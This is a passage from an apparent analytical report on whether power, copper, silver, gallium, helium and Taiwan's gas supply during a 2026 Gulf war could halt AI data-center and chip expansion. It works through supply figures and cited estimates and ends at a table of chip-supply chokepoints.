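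So far companies have not stopped spending. Rabobank expects the five largest cloud companies to invest $745–775 billion in 2026. The risk Krugman described remains, but more than a year later the scarcity has led companies to buy their own power plants.

### How long the delay is

So far, power shortages have delayed data-center construction but not stopped it. More data-center capacity opened in 2025 than in any earlier year, and forecasters who expect half of all projects to be late still expect total capacity to grow fast.

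The length of the delay at a single site depends on whether the developer waits for the grid. Subtracting Rabobank's construction times from its connection times gives a delay of one to six years. The top of that range matches Howden's finding, reported in *Data center power demand is outpacing the grid tenfold* (Lisay, 2026), that power constraints add as much as 72 months to build times. Companies that find another source of power face much shorter delays, though in New Mexico a failed workaround itself caused a two-year delay. Some delays have nothing to do with power. The first 50 MW of a data center in New Jersey took 10 or 11 months instead of the promised four because suppliers delivered late and the equipment took longer to install than planned.

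Sightline's data allows a rough estimate of the delay across the whole industry. If 30–50% of the 16 GW due in 2026 slips, developers will end the year 5 to 8 GW behind. They would then be building 8 to 11 GW a year, and at that pace catching up would take 5 to 12 months. The true delay is probably shorter, because some of the 16 GW was never a serious plan.

Even a three-year freeze on growth in the power supply for AI would set frontier developers back by only about 18 months, based on the earlier estimates for chips and software. The present shortage is much milder than a freeze, so it has probably delayed them by months.

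The delay could grow. Olivia Wang, a Sightline analyst, points out that developers planned the sites due in 2025 before labor and equipment became so scarce, and a quarter of those were still late. The next training runs will also need several gigawatts each, and few places can supply that much soon. Growth would stop altogether only if grid connections, gas equipment, batteries and friendly governments all became unavailable at about the same time, in every country where AI companies can build.

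## Whether there is enough copper and other minerals

Data centers, power plants and the power lines between them all contain a lot of copper, so a lasting shortage would undermine most of the ways developers get around a slow grid. Writers who predict collapse expect such a shortage, and regulators could not end it the way they might clear a backlog of grid connection requests.

### Poorer ore and slower mines

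Much of the best evidence for their view comes from S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026). Mining companies, metal traders and Google supported the study, and miners stand to gain from talk of scarcity, but its figures on ore are hard to dismiss. In 2000, South American mines got 1.3 tons of copper from every 100 tons of ore. By 2024 they got 0.7 tons, so a ton of copper took 143 tons of ore instead of 77. Miners also have to remove waste rock to reach the ore. Worldwide, they removed 1.8 tons of it per ton of ore in 2025, up from 1.47 in 2021. At that ratio, producing a ton of South American copper requires moving about 400 tons of ore and waste rock.

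A new copper mine takes 17 years on average from discovery to first production. Construction takes 2.3 of those years, while exploration, studies, permits and lawsuits take more than 12. The deposits that companies discovered between 2010 and 2020 hold 120 million tons of copper, compared with 389 million for the decade before, though further drilling may show that some of the newer deposits are larger than now estimated.

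Chile mined a quarter of the world's copper in 2021. By 2022 its output had fallen to its 2004 level, which Energy Skeptic's *Enough Copper to Electrify the World* attributes to water scarcity, poorer ore, taxes and uncertain regulation. World mine output was about 23 million tons in both 2024 and 2025, according to Flanagan. Fortune (2026) reports that the price rose from just over $8,000 a ton in April 2025 to more than $13,000 in January 2026, partly because of tariffs and accidents at mines.

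AI companies compete with other buyers for this copper. S&P Global expects demand to grow from 28 million tons in 2025 to 42 million in 2040, mainly for buildings, appliances, power grids, solar farms and electric cars. Data centers account for a tenth of that growth, or 1.4 million tons. Without much more investment in mines, supply in 2040 would fall 10 million tons short. Simon, Cathles and colleagues (2026), in *The widening gap between copper supply and demand*, also think miners are unlikely to meet all this demand in the short to medium term.

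If copper demand starts to outgrow supply, as this kind of forecast predicts, the price rises until some buyers use less or some miners produce more. AI companies are only one group of buyers that might have to use less.

### The source of "30,000 tons per gigawatt"

Alexander writes in Truthdig, without giving a source, that AI data centers need an estimated 30,000 tons of copper per gigawatt. The closest match is the Copper Development Association's *Copper in Data Centers* (2023), an industry study that gives a range of 20 to 40 tons per megawatt. The middle of that range, 30 tons per megawatt, equals 30,000 tons per gigawatt.

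The association's researchers interviewed more than 150 people at over 70 companies and estimated about 400 kilograms of copper per rack. A typical rack drew 10 to 20 kilowatts, and dividing 400 kilograms by those two figures gives exactly 40 and 20 tons per megawatt. But these were conventional racks, and applying the same 400 kilograms to a 120-kilowatt Nvidia rack gives only 3.3 tons per megawatt. The rack alone contains nearly that much, which leaves almost nothing for the cables, transformers and cooling around it. The interviews ended in February 2023, and the association says AI has probably raised the copper content since. The study also makes at least one large error, putting American data-center capacity at over 5 terawatts, more than 40 times the actual world total.

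In *Inside Microsoft Chicago data center*, the blogger warnajith (2010) gives an older figure of 2,400 tons of copper for that single building. Visual Capitalist's figure of 2,177 tonnes is the same amount converted from American short tons. Tom's Hardware's *Why copper markets are feeling the pinch* reports an estimate of 27 tons per megawatt for the site, which would make its capacity about 80 megawatts.

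S&P Global has the most useful estimate, because its analysts added up the copper in each system, including backup equipment. They get 39 tons per megawatt for AI training sites, 47 for those in China, where operators duplicate more of the power equipment, and 21 for cryptocurrency sites, which have no backups. Other analysts quoted by Tom's Hardware put AI sites at 25 to 30. So 30,000 tons per gigawatt is a reasonable rough estimate, though it may be about a quarter too low. Copper use may fall by 4 or 5 tons per megawatt as optical fiber replaces the copper cables between racks.

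### Copper for 100 gigawatts

At 30,000 tons per gigawatt, 100 GW of data centers would need 3 million tons of copper. Spread over five years, that is 600,000 tons a year, or 2.6% of what the world's mines produced in 2025.

The power supply needs copper too. S&P Global expects the lines and renewable plants serving data centers to take 1 million tons in 2040, when it expects developers to add 36 GW of capacity. That is about 28,000 tons per gigawatt, split evenly between lines and generation, and it nearly doubles the total. Peter Schmitz of Wood Mackenzie, quoted in Tom's Hardware, gives a much higher figure for lines. He says new transmission and distribution for data centers could take as much as 5 million tons by 2030. The last row of the table combines the high estimates.

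| What the total includes | Copper for 100 GW (million tons) | Per year over five years (million tons) | Share of 2025 mine output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites at 30,000 tons per GW | 3.0 | 0.60 | 2.6% |
| Sites at 39,000 tons per GW | 3.9 | 0.78 | 3.4% |
| Sites at 30,000, plus lines and power plants at S&P Global's rate | 5.8 | 1.16 | 5.0% |
| Sites at 39,000, plus 5 million tons for lines and 1.4 million for power plants | 10.3 | 2.06 | 9.0% |

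Wood Mackenzie expects far less, with only about 700,000 tons of copper going into the data centers themselves by 2030. That is hard to reconcile with the IEA's projection that the United States alone will add 48 GW of data center capacity. Even if no other country built anything, there would be less than 15 tons per megawatt.

Keeping data centers running takes much less copper than building them, because the cables and transformers outlast the computers. If the owners of 100 GW of data centers replaced every rack every four years, at 3 tons of copper per megawatt, they would need 75,000 tons a year. This is 0.3% of world mine output, and they could recycle the copper in the old racks.

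A 5% or even 9% share of mine output would raise the price for everyone but leave more than nine-tenths for other buyers. A shortage of the metal could stop AI only if all other buyers were supplied before AI companies, or if the supply collapsed.

### Michaux, his critics and the energy cost of ore

The best-known proponent of the view that there is too little metal is Simon Michaux, a geologist and mining engineer. He argues that the world's reserves are too small to replace fossil fuels with renewable energy, or even to meet the present system's long-term demand. He thinks recycling cannot fill the gap because most of the equipment to be recycled does not exist yet.

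His estimates concern the energy transition and do not directly address whether AI can be built. His method compares the amount of a mineral needed with its reserves. By that method, 100 GW of data centers would need about 0.3% of the world's 980 million tons of copper reserves, so AI would run short of copper only if other users took the rest.

The method is also doubtful because reserves grow with prices and exploration, as copper's have since 1970. S&P Global calculates that at the 2025 average price of $9,500 a ton, only about 60% of the capacity in planned mining projects would be profitable, so a higher price would make more of it worth building. Since 2005, companies have also added 400 million tons to their reserves and resources, largely by exploring next to existing mines. Flanagan lists 1.5 billion tons of identified copper, including deposits too poor to mine today, and an estimated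 3.5 billion tons of undiscovered copper.

Arndt and Philibert (2025), in a paper for the French institute Ifri, make this reply to authors who think the energy transition will fail for lack of metals. They add that better technology has let miners work poorer deposits without major increases in energy use.

The Honest Sorcerer disputes this last point in *We Are Not Mining with Renewable Energy*, an essay whose title is a tribute to Michaux. It cites an estimate that the electricity used in Chilean copper production grew by 53.5% between 2015 and 2026 while output grew by 7.5%, which would be a 43% rise in electricity per ton. This counts against Arndt and Philibert's view, although some of the electricity may have replaced diesel.

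He expects the energy needed for mining to double every few decades until it brings civilization to a standstill. The doubling time is plausible if technology does not improve. South American ore grades fell by 44% in 24 years. At that rate, they halve about every 29 years, and the amount of rock miners must crush per ton of copper doubles in the same time.

For AI, though, the energy needed to produce the copper is small. Suppose that producing a ton takes 50 gigajoules. The 30,000 tons in a 1 GW site would then take 0.42 TWh, which the site would use in about 17 days at full power. If ore grades halved and the energy per ton doubled, the copper would take as much energy as the site uses in five weeks, which would still make little difference to developers.

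The Honest Sorcerer has a better argument about the kind of energy mining uses. Mines rely on diesel trucks built mostly from steel. If diesel ran short and miners switched to electric trucks and solar power, they would need copper, lithium and cobalt to build the equipment that mines those same metals. He calls this resource cannibalism. It would make a shrinking supply shrink faster, but he doesn't estimate how much metal the equipment would take. The problem would be minor if a truck used up 1% of the copper it helped to mine, but catastrophic if it used up half.

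He also overstates how much of the rich ore miners have used up. The Kamoa-Kakula mine in the Democratic Republic of the Congo opened in 2021 with ore containing 5.9% copper, eight times the South American average.

He asks what technology will remain in the late 21st century and pictures a scavenger economy followed by a return to the Stone Age over centuries. Like Murphy's forecast, this decline would eventually end AI but would probably leave time to build transformative AI in the 2030s.

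### Silver and gallium

Copper miners respond to the price of copper, but many of the minor metals used in electronics come from producers whose main business is something else, so their output responds less to the prices of those metals.

Silver is the largest example. Data centers will account for more than a tenth of the silver used in electrical and electronic products, according to an industry survey described in Kitco's *A tenth of the silver in electronics is heading to one buyer* (2026). FXEmpire puts this at 91% of the year's forecast shortfall of 46.3 million ounces, or about 42 million ounces (1,300 tons). That is roughly 5% of the 26,000 tons that the USGS (2026) estimates were mined worldwide in 2025. The share of silver that goes to AI and other computing is therefore similar to the share of copper in the worked example. The silver market had already been in deficit for five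 years in a row by 2025, according to the Silver Institute's *Silver Market in a Deficit for Fifth Straight Year*.

According to the Silver Institute, only 28% of mined silver comes from mines that exist mainly to produce it. The rest is a by-product of mining lead, zinc, copper and gold, and its producers give little weight to the silver price. By S&P Global's figures, a copper mine yields about 13,000 ounces of silver for every 1,000 tons of copper. At $13,000 a ton for copper and $67 an ounce for silver, the copper earns $13 million and the silver about $0.9 million. Doubling the silver price would benefit the mine's owner about as much as a 7% rise in the copper price, which is too little to justify a new mine.

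Silver reached a record $121.60 an ounce in January 2026. The world's zinc mines produced 2.6% less in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and its lead mines produced 3.0% less (FXStreet, 2026), so silver output from those mines probably fell too.

Mining Weekly's *Rising investment to keep global silver demand steady in 2026* (2026) reports a forecast that industry will use 2% less silver in 2026, mainly because makers of solar panels are using less of it or switching to other metals. They are responding to a record price, which followed a rush of small investors and was not caused by data centers. Data centers have kept buying silver despite the price.

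Gallium is much scarcer. Manufacturers use it in lasers, power electronics and some specialized chips, but the main AI processors are made of silicon. Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, estimates that the world produced 900 tons in 2025, 99% of it in China. Nearly all gallium comes from refineries that process bauxite, the ore of aluminum.

An aluminum company will not process more bauxite to get a little more gallium, so in principle the demand for aluminum limits the supply of gallium. Production is far below that limit because most refineries don't recover their gallium. Bauxite contains 50 parts per million of gallium on average, so 18 million tons of bauxite hold a year's supply, and the aluminum industry processes far more than that annually. The world's bauxite resources hold over a million tons of gallium.

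More refineries could therefore install the equipment if the price justified it, and some are doing so with government help. AlCircle's *US gallium strategy* reports that Alcoa plans to recover about 100 tons a year at one Australian refinery, and quotes Alcoa's chief executive as saying the company could do the same at others. A plant in Louisiana should add up to 50 tons, according to the USGS, though the company behind it has given no date.

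An AI company could easily afford the gallium it needs. At the average American import price of $580 a kilogram, the world's entire annual output would cost about $520 million, or little more than 1% of the price of a single 1 GW AI data center. Gallium is risky because China has a near-monopoly on it, and the Chinese government banned exports to the United States for most of 2025.

### Who would go short

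AI companies can also outbid most other users of copper. At $13,000 a ton, the 30,000 tons in a 1 GW site cost $390 million, about 1% of what a developer spends on the site and its computers. If the price of copper tripled, the project would cost less than 2% more. Companies that already pay a large premium for on-site power to avoid waiting would not cancel a data center over that increase.

Other buyers are more exposed to high copper prices than data centers are. S&P Global expects high prices to drive substitution mainly in air conditioners, transformers, vehicles and construction, where copper is a large part of the cost. Aluminum can replace copper in many of these uses, but it has only 60% of copper's conductivity, so the wires have to be thicker. That is a serious problem in a crowded server hall, where thick wires block airflow, though a minor one on a pylon. The users who can most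 easily switch are therefore mostly outside data centers, while data center operators have the greatest need for copper and the most money to pay for it.

AI companies have started to secure supplies directly. Fox Business' *Amazon digs deep for AI gold* reports that Amazon's cloud division signed a two-year agreement with the mining company Rio Tinto for copper from a restarted mine in Arizona.

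Even a modest amount of extra demand matters in a tight market. Tom's Hardware reports forecasts of a global refined copper shortage of 150,000 to 400,000 tons in 2026. The 600,000 tons a year in the worked example is more than the highest of these forecasts. Builders, appliance makers and electricity companies in poorer countries would then pay more for copper or do without, partly because of AI. Degrowth writers could fairly object to this, and their objection would be stronger than the prediction that AI will run out of copper.

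A reader of The Honest Sorcerer wonders whether data centers will outbid utilities for copper and energy, "leaving everyone else to scrape by". Outbidding them could also hurt the data centers, because Amazon cannot sign a mining contract for every utility and chip supplier it depends on. On-site generation and aluminum transmission lines only partly solve this problem, so a severe copper shortage could lengthen the delays that developers already face.

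Copper would constrain AI more directly if data centers were built ten times as fast. Adding 200 GW a year, with the power lines and plants to serve it, would take about half of today's mine output, and other users could not give up that much within a few years at any plausible price. S&P Global estimates additions of 20 GW in 2025 and expects no more than 30 GW a year through 2030. If annual additions grew by 50% a year, they would reach 200 GW in the early 2030s, somewhat before the general supply of electricity became a serious constraint. Miners could not open enough new mines by then, since most of the deposits they would need are still being studied or permitted. Growth would have to slow, but existing data centers would keep running.

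## The 2026 Gulf war and other interruptions of chip supplies

Alexander and Bull both argue that AI's supply chain is so tightly connected that losing one part could make the rest fail. The Gulf war tested that claim. The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026, and Iran responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, and bombing gas plants in Qatar. This cut off about 30% of the world's supply of helium, which chipmakers cannot do without. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, also lost a third of its imported gas.

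### What helium does in a chip factory

Etching heats a wafer inside a vacuum chamber, where no air can carry the heat away, so the machines feed a little helium into the narrow gap between the wafer and its holder. Helium conducts heat well and reacts with almost nothing, so it keeps the wafer at an even temperature without contaminating it. Engineers also use helium to find leaks, because its atoms slip through gaps that would stop most other gases. Surya Iyer, president of the American chipmaker Polar Semiconductor, says that 40–50% of the machines in a fab use helium and that production would stop without it, according to 凤凰网's *美伊冲突以来，氦气价格已翻三倍* (2026), a Chinese news report.

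Hydrogen conducts heat better than helium, but it burns. Neon is as unreactive as helium but conducts heat only about a third as well. Moses Chan, a physicist at Penn State University, says in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that neon might also cost 10,000 times as much.

Like silver and gallium, helium is mostly a by-product. It collects in some natural gas fields, and gas companies separate it from the fuel they sell, so a high helium price does little to speed up the opening of new fields. Liquid helium also slowly boils away in its containers, so customers can't easily keep a large reserve on site. Suppliers instead store helium as a gas in underground caverns.

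### How much helium the world lost

On March 2, Iranian drones hit Ras Laffan, the industrial city where Qatar liquefies its gas and extracts its helium. Ballistic missiles hit it on March 18, Taiwan News reports. Qatar halted production after the first attack and declared force majeure, which releases a seller from its contracts when outside events prevent delivery. Alexander predicted that broken commitments of this kind would spread through the system.

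Qatar produced 63 million cubic meters of helium in 2025, a third of the world's output, according to *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry* (Aris, 2026). Edison Group's *The Iran war may have triggered the next global supply shock* puts annual supply at the start of 2026 at about 184 million cubic meters and demand at about 170 million. Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant whom most of the press quoted that spring, told The National (2026) that other sources could replace only about half of the lost supply, counting a new Russian plant, a storage site in Germany and caverns in the United States.

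| | Million cubic meters a year |
|---|---|
| World supply before the war | 184 |
| World demand | 170 |
| Supply without Qatar | 121 |
| Shortfall if nobody replaces the loss | 49 |
| Shortfall if other sources replace half of it | 18–32 |

The last row is a range because Kornbluth's replacements may or may not include the market's existing surplus. The shortfall is 10–19% of demand, which is serious but much smaller than the loss of a third of supply suggests.

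Most of the lost helium supply could also return when the fighting ends. Simorre (2026), in *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz*, estimates that damage from the strikes cut Qatar's helium exports by about 14%, or roughly 9 million cubic meters a year, which is less than the market's surplus before the war. Repairs could take three to five years, but the other 86% of Qatar's helium was unavailable because the plants had shut down and ships could not leave safely. The strait's closure also stranded about 200 of the special containers that carry liquid helium, according to Kornbluth, quoted in the Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry*.

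### Predictions and results

Many observers expected chipmakers to run short of helium within weeks. EMSNow's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock* gave the shortest deadline, at two weeks. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* also reported that fabs were weeks away from being affected, and The Stack reported that some chipmakers might have to start halting processes by the end of April. Kornbluth said that a severe shortage was coming but was still some way off.

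Others disagreed from the start. Oxford Economics expected the AI investment boom to continue because chipmakers could easily outbid other industries for helium. Dan Hutcheson, an analyst at the research firm TechInsights, predicted in March that supply managers would cope. In mid-May, *The Iran War’s Helium disconnect update* (Hutcheson, 2026) reported that ten weeks of war had not measurably affected the chip industry's sales or production.

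TSMC told investors that it expected no near-term impact from material supplies. GlobalFoundries, an American company that makes less advanced chips, expected the shortage to reduce its profit margin by about half a percentage point in each remaining quarter of 2026. The memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix seemed more exposed because they had reported limited stocks of helium, but Hutcheson saw no sign of trouble at either. SK Hynix had said in March that there was "almost no chance" of any effect.

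Ten weeks is too short to be conclusive, because helium stocks might have lasted that long and then run out. But when Marketplace reported on the shortage in November, eight months after it began, Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, had still not heard of any company closing a plant. One of Polar Semiconductor's three helium suppliers was rationing its deliveries to the company.

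AI companies also kept buying computing power, including almost $10 billion worth bought by Anthropic in the third quarter. Anthropic may have used older chips or paid higher prices, but it would be unlikely to spend that much if production of AI chips had halted. High-bandwidth memory is scarce, but it was already scarce in 2025, before the war.

The predicted helium shortage therefore occurred, but it did not stop chip production, contrary to some predictions. Kornbluth had distinguished between a shortage and a shutdown, telling Zawya in March that chipmakers might get 95% of the helium they needed, which suggests that the industry could keep operating.

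### How chipmakers got through

Chipmakers got through the interruption partly because they recycle helium. TSMC expanded its helium recovery after a shortage in 2021, and its fabs now recapture 80–90% of the helium they use. At 80%, TSMC has to buy only a fifth of the helium it uses, so a given stock lasts five times as long as it would without recycling.

Gas suppliers also had more helium in storage than the warnings implied. Morningstar's *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* cites an analyst who says existing caverns hold more than the industry uses in a year. Linde, the world's largest industrial gas company, opened a cavern in Beaumont, Texas, the year before the shock. It can hold more than 3 billion cubic feet (85 million cubic meters), enough to cover the largest shortfall in the table for more than a year and a half, but it was new and may have been far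 from full.

Price was less of an obstacle than availability. Helium spot prices doubled within three weeks and had tripled by October, to between $600 and $1,200 per thousand cubic feet. Even at $1,200, the helium the world uses in a year would cost about $7.2 billion, less than a fifth of the price of a 1 GW AI data center. Most buyers paid less, because spot sales normally make up only about 2% of the market, according to Fortune (2026). Contract prices also rose, but more slowly. DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026) reports that Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest gas supplier, raised its helium prices by an average of more than 30% from July.

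Chipmakers were also among the first customers to get helium when suppliers could not fill every order. Physics Today places them at the top, along with medical imaging. Laboratories and balloon makers were already getting less in March, according to ChemAnalyst's *Helium Supplies Tighten, Forcing Prioritization Toward Critical Industries*. MEXC's *US helium distributor calls force majeure after Qatar LNG attack* (2026) reports that Airgas, an American distributor, put hospitals first and told some other customers to expect at most half of their usual deliveries. Suppliers would probably set similar priorities in a copper shortage.

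Some chipmakers were better protected than others. Simorre writes that smaller companies making older kinds of chips often have no recycling equipment and faced longer waits, higher costs and shrinking margins. Some people in the industry told Simorre that if the disruption lasted beyond the third or fourth quarter, manufacturers might favor their most valuable customers, leaving makers of cars and consumer electronics short of chips. That point has only just arrived, but even if they are right, AI companies would be among the favored customers.

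### Export bans and American helium

Russia and China made the shortage worse by restricting helium exports. Russia imposed temporary controls in April to protect its own users, according to St. John (2026), in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*. China imposed a temporary ban in July. In June, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, had called helium an overlooked bottleneck for AI chips, and Zafar (2026), in *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June*, thought China's ban might prove him right.

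In 2025 Taiwan had bought only about 5% of its helium from China and less than 4% from Russia, so it lost little directly. But the Russian plant was the largest replacement source in Kornbluth's estimate, at 600 to 700 million cubic feet a year, or almost a third of what Qatar had produced. If the controls kept much of that helium off the world market, the shortage was worse than Kornbluth forecast in March, but fabs kept running.

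Taiwan's main problem was its dependence on helium from Qatar. Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, reports that Qatar supplied nearly 88% of Taiwan's imports of helium and similar gases in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. Simorre puts the share at 86%. After the 2021 shortage, Taiwanese companies recycled more helium, but they also came to rely on Qatar for almost all of the rest.

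Taiwan, South Korea and Japan switched helium suppliers quickly, and by July the United States had become their leading source, according to Wang (2026), in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*. American helium exports have risen by 70% since the war began. North America could help because it was still a large producer. The United States and Canada made 46% of the world's helium in 2025, down from three-quarters in 2010.

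The switch replaced one dependence with another, as Wang (2026) warned two weeks later in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*. Most American helium comes from a single plant in Wyoming, and the state supplies about a fifth of the world's total. The American government also no longer has a helium reserve. In 2013 Congress ordered it to privatize the federal helium system, and it completed the sale to the gas company Messer in 2024, less than two years before the war.

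On October 23, 2026, the US Department of Energy listed helium as a critical material. Helium producers can now get more federal financing, and officials will monitor the supply more closely. Audrey Robertson, an assistant secretary of energy, called helium a possible "single point of failure". Blue Spruce plans a new processing plant in Wyoming that would add to the supply. China is planning a helium reserve, and the head of Taiwan's chip industry association has proposed one for Taiwan.

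### Taiwan's electricity during the war

A shortage of gas for power plants could have hurt Taiwan's fabs faster than a shortage of helium. Gas generates 50.6% of the island's electricity, and storage holds only 11 days' supply, according to 三立新聞's *封鎖啟示錄*, a Taiwanese television report. All of that gas arrives by ship as liquefied natural gas (LNG). Qatar supplied 34% of it in 2025, enough to generate about 16% of Taiwan's electricity. TSMC alone uses 9% of the island's electricity, according to CSIS's *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan’s Unique Energy Security Challenge*.

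Taiwan had eleven days' worth of gas in storage, but two-thirds of its supply was still arriving. If nobody had replaced the Qatari third, the stored gas would have lasted about a month. If Taiwan had then gone without the Qatari gas and not cut TSMC's power, everyone else would have had about 18% less electricity.

The government did not have to make that choice. Focus Taiwan describes its three-stage plan. The state-owned importer, CPC, would first redirect cargoes from countries such as the United States and Australia, then arrange swaps with buyers in Japan and South Korea. In the last stage, the island would burn more coal. By mid-March CPC had replaced all 22 Qatari shipments due in March and April, the Taipei Times (2026) reports. Some of the replacements had been bound for Japan or South Korea.

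No Qatari gas reached Taiwan in April or May, according to S&P Global. At the first quarter's pace, Qatar would have delivered about 1.2 million tons in those two months. American suppliers made up much of the shortfall, delivering 0.9 million tons more from March to May than a year earlier. In April, Taiwan also turned to coal, which officials had earlier called a last resort.

The spot price of LNG in Northeast Asia rose from $10–11 per million British thermal units (a measure of heat) to more than $25 in early March, then stayed in the high teens or low twenties through May. Taiwan's economics ministry expected CPC's extra spending on oil and gas to reach about $6.5 billion by June or July. CPC raised the price it charged power plants by almost 42%. Taipower, the state utility, expected the increase to cost it $315 million a month.

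Oxford Economics' *Silicon's Achilles heel is energy supply* (2026) predicted that Taiwan would protect its chip factories by shifting the burden to households and less valuable manufacturers. Instead, the government shifted it mainly to taxpayers. It kept electricity prices down, with local elections due in November, and proposed putting $11 billion of capital into CPC over four years. Simorre points out that the low prices spared large industrial users, including the chipmakers, much of the cost of their own electricity. Low prices also left the state companies with less money for storage tanks and power lines that would help in the next crisis.

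Taiwan's chip factories kept their power. Ong's *Taiwan Pivots to Coal Power as War Disrupts Global LNG Market* (2026) reports that every generating unit was running as scheduled in April. In May the economics ministry said that there had been no shortage of electricity or oil since the war began and that it had secured enough gas through September (Energy Connects, *Taiwan Estimates It Has Enough Gas Supply Through September*, 2026). The government wanted to reassure the public, but a blackout at TSMC would have been hard to hide.

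The Atlantic Council had warned that high summer demand could cause severe shortages or even rationing. In late July, as the war spread to the Red Sea, Taiwan's supply was still stable, according to *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk* (Chuang, 2026). The ministry still moved up its winter planning.

### The strait and Qatar in late 2026

The disruption has now lasted nine months. Before the war, about 138 ships a day passed through the Strait of Hormuz. By December 3, crossings by ships with their transponders on had fallen to 6% of that, or about eight a day, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026). But many ships switch off their transponders to avoid attack. gCaptain's *Hormuz Tanker Traffic Rises This Month Even as Attacks Increase* (2026) puts the average for oil and gas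 tankers alone at more than 26 a day in the first 19 days of November, slightly above October's level. Ships still get through the strait, although using it is dangerous and expensive.

Gas exports have recovered less than oil exports. Qatar's LNG exports were still severely disrupted in October, according to Cyprus Mail's *Qatar LNG exports remain severely disrupted despite recovery in Gulf oil shipments* (2026). The National's *Qatar extends LNG force majeure as Hormuz disruption threatens winter supply* (2026) reports that Qatar had already told buyers in Asia and Europe that their shipments would remain suspended into November and early December. About 17% of Qatar's LNG capacity is offline, and executives told Gnana (2026), in *Qatar LNG won’t return to normal when Hormuz reopens, executives say*, not to expect a quick recovery after the strait reopens.

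Helium supplies have partly recovered. 凤凰网 reported in October that Qatar had resumed some production and that some cargoes were getting out, though far fewer than before the war. In November, Marketplace still described about 30% of the world's supply as cut off, but that figure may overstate the current loss. The industry expects a full recovery to take months or years.

Qatar's state energy company is preparing for the strait to close again. In October it agreed to buy up to 7 million tons of American LNG a year, partly to profit from the high prices another closure would cause, according to MarineLink's *QatarEnergy Purchases Long-Term LNG Supplies In Case of Future Hormuz Disruptions* (2026). That is about 9% of what Ras Laffan can produce.

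### Neon, quartz, gallium and germanium

Chipmakers had survived several earlier interruptions, some of which affected a larger share of the supply.

| Interruption | Share of world supply affected | How long it lasted | Effect on chipmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neon from Ukraine, 2022 | About half of chip-grade neon | Months, and permanently at one plant | Higher prices, no major stoppage |
| Quartz from Spruce Pine, 2024 | Most high-purity quartz | About two weeks before the first restart | No visible loss of output |
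| Chinese controls on gallium and germanium, from 2023 | 99% of gallium and more than half of germanium | Licenses since August 2023, and a ban on sales to the US for most of 2025 | Higher prices outside China, no major stoppage |
| Helium from Qatar, 2026 | About 30% | Nine months so far | Higher costs, no known plant closures |

Neon makes up most of the gas in the lasers that print all but the finest patterns on chips. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the two Ukrainian companies that purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon stopped work. One was in Mariupol, which Russia besieged and captured. Neon prices rose several-fold, but chipmakers used their stocks, recycled more and bought from other countries. EMSNow reports that the shortage led South Korea to diversify its supplies and develop production at home. The neon shortage is a better test of a lasting loss than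 the Gulf war, because the Mariupol plant did not reopen and other producers replaced it. But starting to purify neon elsewhere is much easier than finding a new gas field rich in helium, because neon comes from ordinary air.

In September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded Spruce Pine, the North Carolina town that supplies most of the high-purity quartz for crucibles. Both mining companies stopped production, and one resumed about two weeks later. Crystal growers had enough quartz and crucibles in stock to cover the gap of a few weeks, but such a short interruption doesn't show whether the industry could replace Spruce Pine if its mines closed for years.

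The Chinese controls are a poor test of whether supply interruptions can stop AI, because the main AI processors are made of silicon. China also licensed exports rather than banning them everywhere, so the metals kept reaching most countries. The controls show that a government can deliberately restrict an input for as long as it likes, whereas a storm ends and miners want to reopen afterwards.

### Longer and larger shocks

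In each of these cases, chipmakers lost part of the supply or lost it for a limited time. The whole chip supply chain would probably stop without any helium, and Iyer agrees, but losing 30% of the world's helium is very different from losing all of it. New suppliers replaced some of the lost helium, and the remaining shortage fell mostly on users with less money or lower priority.

A war also differs from depletion, because Qatar's gas is still in the ground and everyone involved wants to sell it again. Buyers can draw on their cavern stores until the strait reopens, but that would not solve the problem if gas fields everywhere were running down. Helium is a good example for collapse writers who argue from depletion, because much of what people release eventually escapes into space and because its supply depends on a fossil fuel industry that these writers expect to decline.

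A slow decline would give chipmakers more time to adapt. A fab that recycles 80% of its helium needs to buy only a fifth as much as a fab without recycling, so the industry could cope with a large permanent reduction in supply if it had several years to install the equipment. A general contraction, in which nobody has anything to spare, would be harder to handle. Taiwan kept its electricity running because American and Australian companies had gas to sell, Japan and South Korea were willing to cooperate, and its government could borrow or raise billions of dollars. Collapse writers could reasonably reply that none of this would be available in the decline they predict. The war does not refute that reply, but it does make a single shortage weaker evidence that the decline has begun.

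If an accident had also closed Wyoming's helium production, the world would have lost another 37 million cubic meters a year. Supply would have fallen to about 84 million, half of demand, before any replacements. A full cavern at Beaumont could have covered that gap for only a year, and suppliers might have had to choose between hospitals and fabs.

The war also came close to interrupting supplies of bromine, which chipmakers use to form circuits. South Korea gets 90% of its bromine from Israel. Ships carrying gas could still reach Taiwan throughout the war. Without them, Taiwan's stored gas would have lasted 11 days.

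## Dependence on Taiwan and other single suppliers

Chipmakers got through the loss of Qatar's helium because they could buy helium from other companies. But a few steps in making an AI chip have only one, two or three suppliers. Each is a chokepoint, a step that so few firms or places can do that losing one stops the rest of production. None of the main chokepoints has ever failed completely, so the evidence is mostly market shares, construction schedules and scenarios.

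### Market shares

| Step | Supplier | Share of world supply |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing the most advanced processors | Taiwan, mainly TSMC | 62–90% |
| Machines for extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML | 100% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Nearly all |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Almost all |

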